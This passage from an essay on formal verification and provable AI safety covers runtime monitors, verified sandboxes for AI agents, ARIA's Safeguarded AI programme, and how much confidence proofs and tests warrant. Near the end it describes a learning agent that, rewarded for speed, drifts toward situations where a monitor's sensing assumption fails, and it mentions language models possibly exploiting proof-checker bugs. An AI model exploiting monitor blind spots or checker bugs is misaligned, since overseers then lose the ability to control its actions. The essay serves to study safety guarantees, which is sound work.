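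Their better argument is that every safety method depends on assumptions about the world, and a world model at least makes them explicit. One participant in the debate suggested calling such results "provable safety modulo assumptions". A company might prove, for example, that its car never causes a collision, provided that the brakes work as specified, the sensors report every obstacle, and other drivers stay within certain limits. If the car does cause a collision, investigators know that an assumption was false or that the proof has an error. Adding "modulo assumptions" to the name also makes the theorem harder to mistake for a promise that the car won't crash.

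### Can anyone write the specification?

Even with a perfect world model, someone has to define harm. Suppose a chatbot must never give harmful advice. Whether advice is harmful depends on who follows it and what happens next, so the definition has to draw on a very detailed world model. One could instead require that the chatbot never give advice it believes is harmful, but then the verifier needs a reliable way to read the chatbot's beliefs. A simpler measure that usually correlates with harm may stop doing so when a capable system optimizes the measure.

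Dalrymple and colleagues reply that most approaches to AI safety need some formal statement of what the system should do, and that AI can help people write and criticize specifications. They also recommend specifying the behaviour of a whole system where its parts are hard to define. For example, a collision is much easier to define than correct recognition of a pedestrian.

These replies work better for cars than for chatbots. Other approaches share the problem, but it is worse for one that offers a guarantee, because a checker will certify the wrong property as readily as the right one. AI assistance also has limits. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey of 38 studies, found that software translating ordinary language into formal specifications usually gets the form right but often gets the meaning wrong.

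A specification can also require more than the world model can support. Dalrymple and colleagues sketch a household robot and require that no harm come to people. Their world model covers the layout of homes, the tasks and the robot's physical limits, but not the people. A complete model would have to include people and what they might do, such as trip over the robot in the dark.

Other critics doubt that hand-written software can ever match learned systems. Nobody has written a conventional program that holds a conversation as well as a neural network does. This is a serious problem for proposals to replace networks with verified code, but not for proposals to keep the network and check its outputs with a verifier.

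Dalrymple and colleagues also observe that a world model can be simpler than a good policy, just as the rules of chess are much simpler than a program that plays well. Proofs about a simple model can still be hard. Checking that a chess move is legal takes an instant, but proving that it doesn't lose can require examining an astronomical number of continuations.

### A learning controller that checks its model

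A controller can compare its world model with reality while it operates. Fulton and Platzer's *Safe AI for CPS* describes how a learning controller can do this. CPS stands for cyber-physical systems, in which software controls physical machinery.

In their example, a car drives in a straight line towards a stationary obstacle. The car is at position p with speed v, and the obstacle is at position o. At least once every T seconds, the controller chooses whether to accelerate at rate A or brake at rate B. A disturbance can change the actual acceleration by up to d_max in the dangerous direction. The car can stop in time if

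o − p > v² / (2·(B − d_max))

The controller may accelerate only if this condition will still hold T seconds later, even with the worst disturbance.

Suppose A is 2, B is 6 and d_max is 1, all in metres per second squared, and T is half a second. At 20 metres per second, or 72 kilometres an hour, the car needs up to 40 metres to stop. If it accelerates for half a second, it can travel up to 10.4 metres and reach 21.5 metres per second, and stopping from that speed takes up to 46.2 metres. It may therefore accelerate only if the obstacle is more than about 56.6 metres away.

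The stopping condition is an invariant, like the one in the binary search. It holds at the start, and neither braking nor a permitted acceleration can make it false, so the car never reaches the obstacle. The theorem prover KeYmaera X checks the proof, which covers every disturbance within the limits. Fulton and Platzer argue against ignoring disturbances that occur only 5 per cent of the time, because one may still happen during a long drive.

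A tool called ModelPlex turns the proved model into two checks that run while the car drives, and proves that these checks are correct. The control monitor tests whether the proof covers a proposed action. The model monitor tests whether the latest measurements fit the equations. The learning algorithm, Justified Speculative Control, then repeats these steps:

1. The model monitor compares the new state with the previous state and action.
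2. If they fit the model, the agent chooses from the actions that the control monitor approves.
3. If they don't fit, the agent may choose any action.
4. The agent acts, observes the result and reward, and updates its policy.

By the theorem, if the equations are accurate, the agent never enters a state that violates the safety condition. This holds during and after learning, whichever learning algorithm the agent uses. However the data from the first nine weeks change the policy, the control monitor will still block unsafe actions in the tenth.

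When engineers understand a machine's physics, this is the strongest guarantee in practice of those described so far for learning agents. The agent never has to try a dangerous action to discover that it is dangerous, and it needs no mentor. But engineers have to supply accurate equations before learning starts.

### After the monitor raises an alarm

On a wet road, the brakes might slow the car by only 3 metres per second squared instead of 6. Suppose the car is travelling at 20 metres per second, 57 metres from the obstacle. The control monitor permits it to accelerate, and half a second later the car is 46.6 metres away at 21.5 metres per second. It then brakes, and after another half second the model monitor detects that the car has slowed less than the equations allow. By then the car is about 36 metres from the obstacle and needs 67 metres to stop. If it keeps braking, it will hit the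 obstacle at nearly 50 kilometres an hour.

The alarm in this example is correct but comes too late. The agent may now choose any action, including accelerating. This rule exists because the list of safe actions came from a model that has just proved wrong, and the action that would help, such as steering off the road, may not be on it. But the rule also removes all protection when the danger is greatest.

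In this situation, a refined version of the algorithm gives the agent a new reward that increases as the measurements match the model's predictions more closely. Fulton and Platzer report that in experiments this quickly brought the agent back to states that the model covers. The result is encouraging but hasn't been proved in general, and they note that safety guarantees are lost unless the model's errors stay within known limits.

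They also describe an agent that starts with several models. It may take only actions that are safe in every model the data haven't ruled out, much as Kosoy's agent checks each action against all its remaining hypotheses. If the car in the example had one model for dry roads and one for wet roads, then when travelling at 20 metres per second it would have to stay more than 100 metres from the obstacle until it had learned that the road was dry. This would prevent the crash above, but it wouldn't help on ice if neither model included ice, or if the road became wet after the car had ruled out the wet-road model.

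The model monitor can only compare measurements with predictions. If a camera fails to detect an obstacle, the measurements may fit the equations until the collision. Fulton and Platzer's proofs cover planning and control, so they depend on the accuracy of the system that turns camera images into positions and speeds.

Dalrymple and colleagues recommend a trustworthy backup system that takes over when the world model appears wrong. Simply switching the AI system off would be dangerous if, for example, it were controlling a moving car. The backup would only need to reach a safe state and would rely on weaker assumptions about the surroundings. They also suggest approving an AI system for a limited time, after which it must pass verification again or stop safely.

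A backup that takes over as late as the alarm in the wet-road example would not prevent the crash. For self-driving cars, Dalrymple and colleagues therefore want the monitor to act before the assumptions fail. For instance, the car could assume weak brakes whenever it detects rain, but this requires someone to have anticipated rain as a problem.

### ARIA's change of direction

Dalrymple was the first director of Safeguarded AI, a £59 million research programme at the British funding agency ARIA. According to the current director's May 2026 programme thesis (Ammann, in *Safeguarded AI*), the original 2024 plan was to show that advanced AI could work in safety-critical industries under mathematical guarantees, and so build agreement that companies should deploy powerful AI only through a "gatekeeper" that verifies what the AI does.

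ARIA has since cancelled an £18 million grant to develop specialized machine learning for the programme and moved the money to tools for modelling and proof. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explains that every new leading model had been more capable than he expected. The grant therefore seemed much less valuable, because ordinary AI progress would probably provide many of the same abilities.

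It also cancelled a second round of funding for applications in physical systems. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page, the programme had relied on the hypothesis that high-risk AI might not become openly available, which turned out to be false. A gatekeeper offers little protection against someone who can use an equally powerful system without one. Ammann adds that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely.

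ARIA's main applications are now in cybersecurity, where eight projects share £22 million to prove properties of production-grade software and hardware. They range from containing AI agents to protecting the code on millions of Android devices. ARIA says that teams in its open call for further projects work in eight-week cycles, and that a separate partner attacks each verified system. This arrangement is sensible because earlier tests of verified software found most of the faults at the boundary of the proof.

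Ammann cites HACMS, an American defence programme, as evidence that the approach can work. Verified components, including seL4, withstood sustained attacks on real systems, one of them a manned helicopter. The people running the ARIA programme, which ends in 2027, still hope to move on to physical systems in which a main controller, a monitor and a backup together meet a specification.

ARIA now mainly funds work on software and digital hardware, where even the critics agree that proofs can work. But it doesn't attribute the change to any failure to model the physical world.

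### Proofs about software and proofs about behaviour

Suppose an AI agent runs inside a verified sandbox, a program that restricts which files the agent can open. A proof that the agent can't read anything outside one folder doesn't need a model of the agent, because it covers every request the agent could make, however clever or malicious, as long as the sandbox's other assumptions hold. Such proofs are becoming much cheaper to produce, as Anthropic's work on 123 open-source libraries showed.

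The same proof doesn't limit what the agent does with the access it has. If it is allowed to send emails, it can send fraudulent ones, and if it writes code that people run elsewhere, that code may be harmful.

*AI Security Priorities* (2026) ranks formal verification of security properties ninth in importance on its research agenda. It describes this verification as a guarantee that AI systems and the infrastructure around them "behave exactly as intended". That claim is too strong even for infrastructure, and for AI systems it is only a hope. The paper concludes more carefully that verification cannot eliminate all risks but can secure substantial portions of the vulnerable components.

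Work on the behaviour of AI agents is less advanced. In the studies that *Toward Safe LLM Agents* covers, monitoring agents as they run is the most mature method and the only one that companies have demonstrably put into production. Its guarantees extend only one or a few steps ahead. No method yet combines soundness, completeness, scalability, a reliable link between formal terms and their real meaning, and little loss of usefulness.

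In one surveyed study, blocking most of the individually unsafe actions didn't reliably lead to safe completion of the task. For example, an agent might cancel a customer's flight and then be unable to book a replacement because the monitor rejects the payment. The customer would have no flight even though the monitor allowed every action the agent completed.

Some researchers are more optimistic. *Formal Methods for Frontier AI Systems*, a PLDI keynote in June 2026, presented methods for certifying that a model writes secure code or avoids catastrophic conversations, with stronger guarantees about new cases than benchmarks or attempted attacks provide. To certify conversations, someone still has to define which ones count as catastrophic and which ways of talking to the model the certificate covers, and the guarantee doesn't apply if a user finds another way.

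## How much confidence should a proof add?

Every guarantee described so far rests on assumptions that somebody has to judge. Anyone deciding whether to rely on a guarantee needs to know how much its proof should change their estimate of the risk. Computer scientists began arguing about this in the 1970s, when hardly anyone had verified a useful program, and some concluded that a proof shouldn't change the estimate at all.

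### Proofs that nobody reads

De Millo, Lipton and Perlis (1979), in *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs*, argued that mathematicians believe a theorem because colleagues have listened to the proof, refereed it, put it into their own words and used the theorem elsewhere without trouble, not because of a chain of logical steps. A written proof alone is weak evidence. In 1879 Alfred Kempe published a proof that four colours are enough for any map, and it stood for 11 years before another mathematician found a fatal flaw. In a later case, an American and a Japanese group announced contradictory results in topology. They exchanged proofs, and nobody could fault either one until a third group's work supported the Americans.

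They argued that proofs about programs get no such scrutiny because nobody wants to read them. They imagined a programmer who feeds 300 lines of code to an automatic verifier and gets back a 20,000-line proof and the message "VERIFIED". Changing one line of the program might require a new proof, so no community would form around the old one. They concluded that verification was "bound to fail" and could not affect anyone's confidence in a program.

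They also predicted that the message would never appear for a real program, but it has for seL4 and CompCert. Proof checkers now do much of the work that they thought only human readers could do. Changing something already verified can still take a lot of work, as seL4's developers found when their work on timing broke hundreds of existing proofs.

Their argument about specifications has lasted better. A program's requirements begin as informal wishes, so the step of turning them into a formal specification has to be informal too, and no proof covers it. Real specifications are also long and peculiar. The French national railway's payroll needed more than 3,000 pay rates, including separate ones for going uphill and downhill.

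The computer scientist Leslie Lamport replied to the paper in a 1979 *Letter to the Editor*. In a later note on that letter, he wrote that the paper made excellent observations but reached some wrong conclusions. He thought it contrasted sensible engineers who ignored verification with only the most naive of verification's supporters. The paper still divides people. Lipton (2019) relates in *A Polemical Overreach* that when an editor chose it for a collection of classic papers, a colleague objected to its "polemical overreach".

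Ivan Gavran went through the objections again in August 2026. Aktagon's *The Case Against Formal Verification, 50 Years Later* (2026) summarizes the verdicts:

| Objection from 1979 | Verdict in 2026 |
|---|---|
| Belief in proofs comes from a social process | True, but not a reason to abandon verification |
| Specifications are unreliable | Still true in part, though newer languages let people explore edge cases |
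| Fully automatic verification is out of reach | Plausible then, but AI tools are closing the gap |
| A "VERIFIED" stamp would harm understanding and weaken other defences | Wrong, because it assumes the worst of tools and engineers |
| Real systems are too messy to specify | Partly true |
| Reliability takes much more than verification | True, and the strongest of the six |

The verdict on the "VERIFIED" stamp seems too generous. VIPER's advertisements and libcrux's status table both led people to believe in proofs that didn't exist or that nobody had checked. De Millo and colleagues had their own example in Euclid, a programming language intended for verified programs. Its designers expected verified programs to have no errors, so they made no special provision for handling errors while a program ran, which leaves nothing to limit the damage if an assumption fails.

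### Fetzer's objection

In *Program Verification* (1988), the philosopher James Fetzer argued instead that verification could not, even in theory, be a completely reliable way to guarantee a program's performance. A proof can settle what an algorithm does because an algorithm is a logical structure. But a program running on a machine is a causal model of that structure, and what it does depends on physical facts.

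Fetzer's article caused an uproar. Its critics replied in an angry letter, *Editorial Process Verification*, that Fetzer had misrepresented the field, since an absolute guarantee was never the purpose of verification. Peter Ladkin, a specialist in system safety, points out in *Fetzer* (2019) that verification isn't impossible, because one step of logic proves that any program, including one running on real hardware, meets a specification logically equivalent to "true".

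Ladkin's refutation works only because that specification rules nothing out. Fetzer is right that proving a useful one, such as "the brakes engage within a tenth of a second", requires premises about hardware that nobody can prove. But eclipse predictions also rely on physical premises that nobody can prove, and people sensibly book hotels based on them. If "guarantee" doesn't mean certainty, the dispute is mostly about how much doubt remains.

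### Adding doubt about the argument

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, give a formula for including that doubt. Let X be a disaster and A the statement that the argument for safety is sound. Then

P(X) = P(X|A)·P(A) + P(X|¬A)·P(¬A)

P(X|A) is the probability of disaster if the argument is sound, P(X|¬A) is the probability of disaster if it is unsound, and P(¬A) is the probability that it is unsound. A typical safety report includes only P(X|A).

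Suppose a proof limits the probability of disaster to 10⁻⁹. Its assumptions hold with probability 0.99, and if they don't, disaster has a probability of 0.1. The total is

0.99 × 10⁻⁹ + 0.01 × 0.1 ≈ 0.001

which is a million times the figure in the theorem. Nearly all of it comes from doubt about the assumptions. A stronger theorem with a limit of 10⁻¹² would leave the total at 0.001, but raising P(A) to 0.999 would cut it to 0.0001.

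How much confidence the proof adds depends on what people knew before. If there had been a 5 per cent chance that a fault in the program would cause disaster even with every assumption true, the total chance of disaster was about 5 per cent, and the proof reduces it about fiftyfold, to 0.1 per cent. If careful testing had already reduced the chance of disaster from such a fault to 0.01 per cent, the total was 0.11 per cent, and the proof reduces it by less than a tenth, again to 0.1 per cent.

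According to Ord and colleagues, a sound argument needs an adequate theory, an adequate model and correct calculations. Machine checking helps mainly with the calculations. Their example of an inadequate model is the Castle Bravo nuclear test of 1954. The designers understood the physics, but their model left out reactions involving lithium-7. The bomb yielded 15 megatons instead of the predicted 4 to 8, and its fallout killed a crew member on a Japanese fishing boat.

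Unsound arguments aren't rare. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 biomedical papers would be retracted if all journals received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. The true rate of serious flaws must be higher, since many flawed papers aren't retracted.

Their main example is the fear that particle accelerators might destroy the Earth. A 1999 analysis of one such danger at the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider, an American accelerator, put the risk below 2 × 10⁻⁹ per year. The argument had about 30 steps. If each step had a 1 in 10,000 chance of error, the chance of at least one error would be about 0.3 per cent, more than a million times that limit.

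The argument had a gap. It relied partly on the Earth and other bodies having survived natural collisions of the same kind, but if the Earth had not survived, nobody would be here to notice. Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed this out five years after the accelerator started running. Their corrected calculation gave an even lower risk, so the error was harmless, but nobody could have known that beforehand.

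Physicists have mentioned much smaller probabilities. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that Michelangelo Mangano, who co-wrote a safety analysis of the Large Hadron Collider, spoke of probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰. A probability that small can only be a value of P(X|A).

When an argument puts a risk at one in a billion, doubt about the argument is more likely to raise the estimate than lower it, because almost any other value is higher. For an ordinary risk, such doubt might just as well lower the estimate.

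A second, independent argument reduces the doubt. Physicists expected any black holes created in the collider to evaporate at once. In case that was wrong, they also argued that cosmic rays would create similar black holes in dense stars, and that dangerous ones would have destroyed those stars long ago. There would be reason to worry only if both arguments failed.

The weakest part of the method is P(X|¬A). Ord and colleagues admit that people have very little idea what value to give it for the collider, and the 0.1 in the example above has no better basis. The cautious choice is to set P(X|¬A) to 1, which makes the total risk at least as large as the probability that the argument is unsound.

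### Why testing alone isn't enough

Testing doesn't solve this problem, even though it exercises the whole system, including the parts whose correctness a proof assumes. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) shows why. Suppose the probability that an aircraft's control system fails on a ten-hour flight must be no more than 10⁻⁹. A system that just meets this standard runs for an average of 10¹⁰ hours before it fails.

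| Copies tested at once | Expected time until the first failure |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.1 million years |
| 10 | 114,000 years |
| 100 | 11,400 years |
| 10,000 | 114 years |

Even then, a single failure would give only a rough estimate of the rate.

Engineers can also fix bugs as they find them and extrapolate the improvement. In an experiment that Butler and Finelli reanalysed, a program's probability of failing on an input fell from 0.98 to 0.0008 as programmers removed the first few bugs. If the trend continued, the program would be good enough after 23 fixes, but finding the 23rd bug would take about 340,000 years of testing at ten inputs a second.

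Testing is more practical for systems that receive inputs slowly. If a system receives one input a day and each test takes a tenth of a second, the expected time falls to about 16 months. A fast simulator could similarly speed up robot testing, but the results would then depend on the further assumption that the simulator is accurate.

### The probability of perfection

A proof and a set of tests can together support a claim that neither could support alone. Littlewood and Rushby (2012), in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, showed how to do this for systems like the one at Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station where either of two protection systems can shut down the reactor. The main system has about 100,000 lines of code, too many for anyone to plausibly claim that it has no faults, but the backup is simple enough for someone to make that claim plausibly.

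Littlewood and Rushby call a component perfect if it will never have a critical failure, however long it runs. A program can meet its specification and still fail because the specification is wrong, so a proof of correctness is strong evidence of perfection but doesn't establish it.

Let P_A be the probability that the main system fails when the reactor needs it, and P_B the probability that the backup is imperfect. One can't normally multiply the failure rates of two programs, because programs from separate teams tend to fail on the same difficult inputs. Two programs that each fail once in 1,000 demands will usually fail together more than once in a million. A perfect backup, though, handles difficult inputs as reliably as easy ones. Littlewood and Rushby also make the harsh assumption that an imperfect backup fails every time the main system does. With these two facts, multiplying is legitimate,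 and only mistakes that affect both systems remain:

P(failure) ≤ C + P_A × P_B

C is the probability of such a shared mistake, for example a misunderstanding of what the reactor needs.

They suggest 10⁻⁵ for C, 10⁻³ for P_A and 10⁻² for P_B, which gives 2 × 10⁻⁵. With these figures, a backup with only a 99 per cent chance of perfection makes the plant's protection 50 times as reliable as the main system alone. But better proofs soon stop helping. Reducing P_B a hundredfold, to 10⁻⁴, only halves the total, because C accounts for nearly all of what remains.

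Shared mistakes do happen. In 2005 two engines of an Airbus A340 stopped over Europe because their tanks were empty, although other tanks held plenty of fuel. The computer that moved fuel between tanks was giving the right commands but could no longer send them. A separate device was supposed to warn of low fuel, but the aircraft's warning computer was designed to ignore it unless both fuel computers had failed. Littlewood and Rushby trace the lost commands and the ignored warning to the same misconception about how to judge whether a fuel computer was healthy. Mistakes of this kind are a good reason for British assessors to refuse, as they often do, any claimed failure probability below about 10⁻⁴ or 10⁻⁵.

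The idea also applies to a single component. *What Does V&V Achieve* (Rushby, 2010) notes that the probability of perfection is a lower bound on reliability. If a controller has a 99 per cent chance of being perfect, the chance that it ever fails is at most 1 per cent, even over a trillion steps. A controller known only to fail on average once in a million steps has a 63 per cent chance of failing within the first million. This difference is the best reason to want a proof for an agent that runs for a long time and can make irreversible errors.

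Tests can then raise the probability of perfection. Suppose assessors start with a 90 per cent probability of perfection and think that an imperfect version would fail once in 1,000 demands. After 5,000 realistic tests without a failure, Bayes' theorem reduces the probability of imperfection from 10 per cent to about 0.07 per cent. If an imperfect version would fail only once in a million demands, the same tests leave that probability at almost 10 per cent. Assessors can therefore use tests to remove doubts about common failures, but they have to rely on the proof for rare ones.

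Littlewood and Rushby consider values of P_B between 10⁻² and 10⁻⁴ credible for well-verified components. They say that nobody has experience assessing such probabilities, so these values are informed guesses.

### Where could a number come from?

Individual cases such as IronFleet, VIPER, WPA2, OCB2 and libcrux don't establish how often earlier proofs have failed. Researchers publish a paper when a verified system breaks, but not when it runs for another year without failing, which makes proofs look less reliable than they are. Few people search hard for faults in obscure verified programs, though, and undiscovered faults make proofs look more reliable. To measure the failure rate, someone would have to choose a set of verified systems in advance and follow all of them.

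The old record may also be weak evidence about new proofs. Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, guesses that AI has multiplied the volume of "formally verified software" by perhaps a thousand. People used to trust that a verified compiler came with a meaningful theorem because the work was laborious and the researchers' reputations depended on it. CompCert and seL4 also went through extensive peer review, and other groups built on them. Little of this is true of a new proof that an AI system wrote against a specification nobody has examined. The argument resembles that of De Millo and colleagues, but it concerns social scrutiny of definitions instead of proofs.

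Failed attempts to break an assumption are better evidence for it, if the people trying would probably have succeeded had it been false. Suppose an assumption has a 90 per cent chance of being true. If a team that would find an existing flaw 80 per cent of the time finds nothing, the probability rises to about 98 per cent. If the team would find it only 10 per cent of the time, the probability rises to about 91 per cent. Few assumptions about learning agents have faced challenges as serious as those that the assumption that factoring is hard has survived. Ord and colleagues recommend arranging such challenges, with a "red" team trying to demonstrate a risk while a "blue" team tries to assess it objectively.

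Tests at the verification boundary take less effort, and the bugs in IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar suggest that they are worth running. In *How Does Formal Verification Affect Software Testing*, Regehr expects programs to combine code proved correct, code proved free of certain bugs and code not verified at all. Tools could then direct tests to the parts where a proof guarantees least. Regehr adds that even fully verified software may behave unexpectedly, for example when a slight change in an input makes the output jump.

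### Learners that find the exceptions

These estimates all treat the chance of encountering a situation that violates an assumption as constant. Butler and Finelli's calculation gives each input the same probability of causing a failure. Littlewood and Rushby require tests to have exactly the same mix of demands as real use. But a learning agent's actions affect which situations it encounters, so the mix changes as it learns.

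A monitor like Fulton and Platzer's permits a car to accelerate only if the nearest obstacle is far enough away. The proof assumes that the car's camera detects every obstacle, but the camera might miss some when the sun is low. If the car is rewarded for arriving quickly, it could learn to prefer roads facing the sun, where the monitor makes it brake less often. Engineers might have found that the assumption fails on 1 per cent of journeys, but after training it could fail on half of them. This can happen without the car trying to deceive anyone because, at least until it hits something, it can't distinguish a faster road from one where the camera misses obstacles.

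A more capable learner would presumably find more of these exceptions, faster. Cryptographers already expect this of attackers. With such a learner, it is safer to ask whether the agent could make an assumption false than how often it is false by chance. Some assumptions are more vulnerable to this than others. An agent can't make factoring easier by choosing a different road, but it can affect what its sensors detect and how closely its supervisor pays attention. Keles notes that people discussing new Lean proofs already consider whether a language model exploited a bug in the kernel.

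### What should a guarantee disclose?

Keles wants people to stop using the phrase "formally verified software" and instead state which properties have been proved about each program, what hasn't been proved, and what users have to trust. Cohn asked much the same of chip makers in the 1980s.

Keles's reason is that a person can easily check a bug report, whereas a proof makes a claim about every case, and a mistake in a definition, a model or the checker can invalidate that claim. Making the trusted parts smaller, as proofs about compiled code do, reduces this risk but doesn't remove it. Keles credits recent announcements by Anthropic and Google DeepMind with stating such limits.

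A list of assumptions doesn't show which ones to worry about. It can present "the processor follows its manual" and "the mentor always answers in time" as though they were equally safe. Ord and colleagues want risk assessments to address the reliability of their own arguments, and Littlewood and Rushby want assessors to put numbers on their doubts. Since nobody has a sound basis for those numbers yet, it would be more honest to give the evidence for each assumption, including who has tried to break it and how.

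Some of what people want from a system may be impossible to specify. Keles compares software to a car. An engineer can define precisely what the engine should do but has no formula for a good seat, and software close to its users is more like the seat. A proof about the parts that can be specified shouldn't be treated as a proof about the whole system.

De Millo and colleagues complained that a programmer who sees "VERIFIED" still doesn't know the limits within which the program will work, or what happens when it exceeds them. seL4's published assumptions describe many of those limits. Developers less often explain what happens beyond them, and the resulting behavior can be alarming. The basic version of Fulton and Platzer's algorithm lets the car take any action once the monitor detects that the model is wrong.
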